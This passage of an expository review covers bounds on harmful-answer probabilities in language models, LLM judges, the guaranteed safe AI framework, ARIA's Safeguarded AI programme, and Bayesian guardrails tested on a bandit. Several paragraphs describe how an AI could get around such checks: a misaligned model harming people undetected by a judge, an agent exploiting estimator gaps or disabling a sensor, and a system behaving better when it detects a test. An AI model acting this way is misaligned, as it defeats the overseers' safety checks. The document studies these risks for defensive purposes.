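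Angell and colleagues, like Nazeri and colleagues, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average weight over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of p. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

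Such estimates can reveal much more than a single answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

As with the marginal likelihood, dividing one of these unbiased estimates by 20 gives a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence, if the researchers chose the altered model before drawing the samples. There is no matching upper bound. If the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and researchers can't detect this from the samples. Angell and colleagues report estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but their comparison with 10,000 plain samples can't confirm values that small.

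In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only a model's answers, so they could also test proprietary models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimate how often artificially generated prompts lead to extremely long or repetitive answers, which are costly but not harmful in the usual sense. They claim accuracy only for probabilities that plain sampling could also measure.

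### Other prompts, tools and the judge

Even a tight upper bound for one prompt may not hold if the wording changes slightly. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rephrasings.

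We can extend bounds from single prompts to a distribution of prompts by sampling prompts at random and computing a Clopper–Pearson confidence bound from the results. Wadhwa and colleagues did this for risky prompts and showed with 95% confidence that at least 89% of their toxicity prompts are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. By the same calculation, if BEAVER proved all 300 prompts in a random sample safe, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the distribution is safe. But users may write prompts that the distribution doesn't contain, and attackers will look for unsafe prompts in the remaining 1%.

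A model that uses tools faces a new prompt at every step, because each web page or program output it reads becomes part of its input. A bound for the first prompt doesn't cover later ones. Even with a valid bound of 1% for every step, the probability of harm over 100 steps could be as high as 100%, or 63% if the steps were independent. A sequence of actions can also do damage even if every message looks harmless on its own. Angell and colleagues outline how to extend their method to longer conversations, which requires a simulated user, but they tested only single answers. Some safety proposals would instead use a Bayesian predictor to bound the harm from an action.

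Finally, all these bounds apply to answers that the judge flags as harmful. In most of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a word list, so a refusal that contained one of the words would count as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a valid upper bound for a perfectly harmless model can't be below 0.1%. Missing harmful answers is more dangerous, because the bound can then be lower than the true probability of harm. If the judge flags only half of the harmful answers, and the bound on flagged answers is one in a million, the probability of a harmful answer could be as high as two in a million.

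We can bound the judge's error rate in the same way. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies Clopper–Pearson to the share of malicious inputs that a language model acting as judge fails to catch. If a judge catches all of 300 labelled examples, we can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1%, provided the examples are a random sample of the cases it will face. Such a sample is hard to collect for a model that rarely gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge doesn't detect.

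## Safety proposals that would require certified inference

Some researchers propose requiring a certificate before an AI system can act. A system that runs a power grid or a pumping station would need a checkable bound on the probability of harm, and a gatekeeper would block any action without one. Ermon wanted certificates for a similar reason, because agents act on the probabilities they compute. The newer proposals also require certificates to cover an action's effects on the outside world, not just the calculation behind it.

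### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal is guaranteed safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers published in 2024. As Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, it has three components:

- a world model, which describes how actions affect the world and can be a distribution over several hypotheses
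- a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable states of the world
- a verifier, which checks whether an action or a policy violates the specification

Suppose a program at a pumping station proposes to open a valve, and the specification requires the probability of a flood to be at most 1%. If the world model is a Bayesian network, a verifier has to compute or bound that probability, which is ordinary probabilistic inference and just as hard. If the program learned its world model from data, the verifier also needs the posterior over hypotheses.

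The framework grades verifiers by the strength of their assurance and has similar scales for world models and specifications. At level 0, the verifier produces no quantitative guarantee. A procedure that approximates the probability ranks higher if we know how fast its answer converges. A stronger verifier returns a formal proof of the bound, which a proof checker can confirm. For the valve, a Gibbs sampler would be at the bottom of the scale even if its diagnostics looked good. An approximate counter with an (ε, δ) guarantee would be in the middle, and a compiled graph with an accepted certificate would be near the top.

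Critics argue that only near-certainty is enough for the worst dangers. For example, a machine that synthesizes DNA to order would be unacceptable even if it produced a dangerous pathogen only 1% of the time. Supporters answer that the specification can allow a small probability of failure, so nobody has to prove that failure is impossible. Both points seem right. A bound of one in a trillion per order would be very useful, but it would have to hold for every possible order. A bound on the average order wouldn't be enough, because attackers could choose the orders most likely to produce a pathogen.

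### What became of Safeguarded AI

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put the framework into practice. Dalrymple directed it, and Bengio joined as scientific director. They wanted to build a gatekeeper, an AI system that would use mathematical models and proofs to check other AI systems in areas such as transport and energy. t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, a German article from August 2024, called such gatekeepers purely hypothetical and noted that formal verification worked only for fairly small systems.

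ARIA also funded nine teams to work on quantitative guarantees for particular industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the projects. One applies PRISM, a tool that computes probabilities in models of random processes, to AI that manages business processes. The other concerns AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators have been reluctant to adopt such AI without safety guarantees.

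In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, for which it had reserved £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. In January 2026, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told The Guardian that the science for making advanced systems reliable probably wouldn't arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides.

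Dalrymple has become technical advisor, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. Ammann's updated thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds another reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now goes towards an open-source toolkit that helps AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks the results. The programme ends in late 2027.

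ARIA still wants certificates, but it has largely given up on making them a condition for deploying powerful AI. Its plan also still includes probabilities, since a specification could, for example, limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. But the first applications will probably do little for certified inference, because a proof that a firewall never lets a forbidden packet through, for example, involves no probabilities.

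### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues study a verifier that doesn't know which world model is right. They assume a Bayesian oracle, which returns the exact posterior probability of every theory, and use it to bound the probability of harm under the true theory.

They illustrate the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. A majority vote could miss a real danger, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound. In practice, some far-fetched theory nearly always predicts disaster, so the method has to leave out implausible theories.

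Suppose there are three theories about the pipe behind the valve:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound pipe | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| worn seal | 0.098 | 0.05 | 0.0049 |
| cracked pipe | 0.002 | 0.9 | 0.0018 |

The products add up to 0.0076, the average probability of a flood under the posterior. This is below the limit of 1%, so a verifier that used the average would let the program open the valve. But if the pipe is cracked, opening the valve will almost certainly cause a flood.

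The simpler of the two methods requires independent observations from a fixed distribution. It finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ P(harm | τ̃), where τ̃ maximizes P(τ | data) × P(harm | τ).

Here τ̃ is the worn seal, so the bound is 5%. (If a flood did happen, the worn seal would also be its most probable explanation.) The bound is valid once the true theory has the highest posterior. The product for τ̃ is at least as large as the product for the true theory, so if τ̃'s posterior is no larger than the true theory's, τ̃'s probability of harm can't be smaller than the true theory's.

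If the true theory had a positive prior probability, then with probability 1 it will have the highest posterior probability once there is enough data. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the pipe is cracked, the 5% bound is far too low, and nothing in the calculation shows this.

Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The general method does without it. List the theories from most to least probable, and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

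P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) among the theories kept.

The bound holds simultaneously for all actions and times, so the agent can apply it repeatedly without lowering the confidence level.

If the three theories had equal priors, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.05/3, or 0.0167. At about that value, the cracked-pipe theory is excluded and the bound is 5%. For 99.5% confidence, α must be below 0.0017, so the cracked-pipe theory is included and the bound rises to 90%.

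The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. In this example, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior starts at 3, and on average new evidence does not increase it. By the same argument as for a barrier certificate, the probability that it ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%. So with probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior stays above 1/60, and a theory with a posterior of 0.002 can be left out.

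Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory. For the valve, the bound is 29% at 95% confidence but 294% at 99.5%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

A user who doesn't know which theory is true usually doesn't know its prior probability either, but a lower limit is enough. This limit can be tiny when there are many theories. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below 4 × 10⁻³². A single alarming theory that the data have not firmly ruled out can also keep the bound close to 1.

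### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms. There are ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features set at random. Ten hidden bits determine which features are rewarded, so there are 1,024 theories, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. An arm's reward is the number of rewarded features it has, plus random noise.

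If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold at the expected value of the best arm's mean reward. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so it tends to choose the most dangerous ones. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds and also ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

Each guardrail blocks an arm if its estimate of the probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. These are the results over 10,000 episodes:

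| Estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| true probability, for comparison | almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| average under the posterior | no deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones |
| general bound, α close to 0 | almost every action blocked, few deaths, little reward |
| general bound, middling α | similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
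| general bound, α close to 1 | few actions blocked, frequent deaths |
| bound for independent data | about as cautious as the general bound with a low α |

A 10% limit is dangerous even with perfect knowledge, because an agent that takes a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds dies in 93% of episodes.

The results don't strongly support the cautious bound. With 1,024 equally likely settings of the hidden bits, a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001. An α small enough for a useful guarantee therefore probably blocks nearly everything. The agent could act at intermediate values of α, but the simple average did about as well as the bound.

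Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when the true probability of harm was 50%, a large α usually made the bound too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

### Replacing the oracle with a neural network

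Realistic world models have far too many theories for exact calculation. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect to train a neural network to approximate the posterior, possibly combined with Monte Carlo methods. They list the network's error as an open problem because they don't yet know how to correct for it conservatively.

A very small error can matter. Suppose we want 99.5% confidence for the valve, and the network gives the cracked pipe a posterior of 0.001 instead of 0.002, with the difference going to the sound pipe. The total variation distance from the true posterior is only 0.001, but the cracked pipe drops out and the bound falls from 90% to 5%.

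As with other rare dangers, a bound on the relative error would be more useful than a bound on the absolute error. If we knew that every estimated posterior was within a factor of 2 of the true one, we could halve α, and the set would again contain the true theory with the stated confidence. We would also need a similar certificate for the probability of harm under each theory.

The search for the most cautious theory is also difficult to certify, because the verifier needs proof that no plausible theory predicts more harm than the candidate, just as certifying a most probable explanation requires proof that no other is more probable. Branch and bound can supply such proofs for problems with explicit tables, but theories generated by a neural network aren't given as tables.

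More computing power should bring a well-designed estimator closer to the true posterior, so more powerful AI would come with better safety estimates. But as with Markov chains, convergence in the limit can't be used to determine how large the error is with the computing power available now.

Bengio and colleagues raise the concern that the agent may also exploit the remaining errors. An estimator that overlooks one dangerous action in 10,000 would look excellent in a test on random actions. An agent that gains from dangerous actions and can propose a million of them may well find the ones the estimator overlooks.

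Four of the seven researchers, including Bengio, list an affiliation with LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. The version of their paper that lists LawZero still includes the approximation error among its open problems.

### When the world model is wrong

The bounds assume that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each extra tail divides them by 1.5. In more than half of all cases, one side leads by at least 20 after 1,000 tosses, which makes a Bayesian reasoner over 99.9% sure of a false theory. More data doesn't help, because the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one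 theory and near-certainty in the other.

One reply is to monitor the system while it runs. Ammann wants the toolkit to check whether new observations fit the world model and to report anomalies. This would work for the coin, since 510 heads is far from the 600 ± 15 that the first theory predicts. But monitoring helps only if the error shows up in the data before it does damage. If nobody has ever opened the valve at full pressure, the data may fit the model until someone does.

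Another reply is to stay with systems that people can describe almost completely. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. What has to be described there is mostly the processor and its instructions.

Critics respond that the most feared dangers are different, because proving that a DNA machine will never cause harm or that an AI system will never escape human control would require an extremely detailed simulation of large parts of the physical world. They suspect that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would need nearly as much detail as one close to certainty. Improving the verifier cannot resolve this objection, because a verifier only computes what follows from the world model.

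### Specifying harm

The verifier also needs harm to be defined as an event with a probability. Bengio and colleagues propose treating different interpretations of a written rule as different theories. If a rule forbids "damage to the building" and it is unclear whether a wet cellar counts, the cautious bound would be calculated as if it does, provided that reading is plausible enough. They describe turning ordinary language into such interpretations as another open problem.

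Sensors raise a subtler problem, because while a sensor works, no amount of data can distinguish a theory in which harm means a flood from one in which harm means that the sensor has recorded a flood. An agent could then avoid "harm" in the second sense by disabling the sensor. The general method partly addresses this. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay on the list until the sensor first fails. If the correct theory also classifies tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the data would start to favour the wrong theory.

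Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore includes work on tools for auditing them and on how the people affected can help decide which risks are acceptable. A regulator would also need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system actually in use.

### Scale and excessive caution

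Ammann acknowledges that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with the size of the system. She proposes that AI search for proofs and a small, trusted program check them. Lyapunov functions illustrate why this might work. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, and it can prove that the system settles down. These functions may be very hard to find, but they are usually much easier to check. Researchers now train neural networks to find them for systems where finding them by hand would be impractical.

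This is a reasonable bet for controllers and ordinary software, but less convincing for large language models, where even the bounds for single prompts are far too loose to rule out rare harm.

A valid bound can also be so cautious that the system becomes useless. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, data from other days can't refute the theory that the pipe will burst the first time anyone opens the valve on 29 February. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but they have not yet bounded how much the guardrail would hamper the agent.

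Blocking an action is safe only if there is a safe alternative. In the bandit, the episode ends when the guardrail blocks every arm, but a car in fast traffic can't safely stop. Ammann describes a more practical design that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

### A condition or a piece of evidence

A strict requirement for certificates could also exclude the safer system. Suppose one driving system has a proven accident probability of at most 1 in 10,000 trips, while another has no certificate but has completed a million test trips without an accident. We can be 95% confident that the second system's accident rate is below 3 in a million trips under the test conditions. A rule that allowed only the first system could lead to more than 30 times as many accidents as using the second.

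Supporters of certificates can reply that the test result holds only for conditions like those in the test. Attackers look for untested inputs, and a capable AI system might recognize a test and behave better during it. A certificate that covers all inputs doesn't have this weakness, as long as the world model it relies on is right.

Requiring certificates therefore makes most sense where the world model is nearly complete, a safe fallback exists and attackers make testing unreliable. Security software and some industrial controllers fit this description. A general-purpose assistant also faces many attackers, but nobody has a nearly complete model of the world it acts in. For such an assistant, a certificate for part of the system is better treated as one piece of evidence among several.

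A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers' safety cases currently rest mainly on tests of what a model can do and on safeguards around it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases, cites, among other works, a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks and an open-source tool for auditing models.
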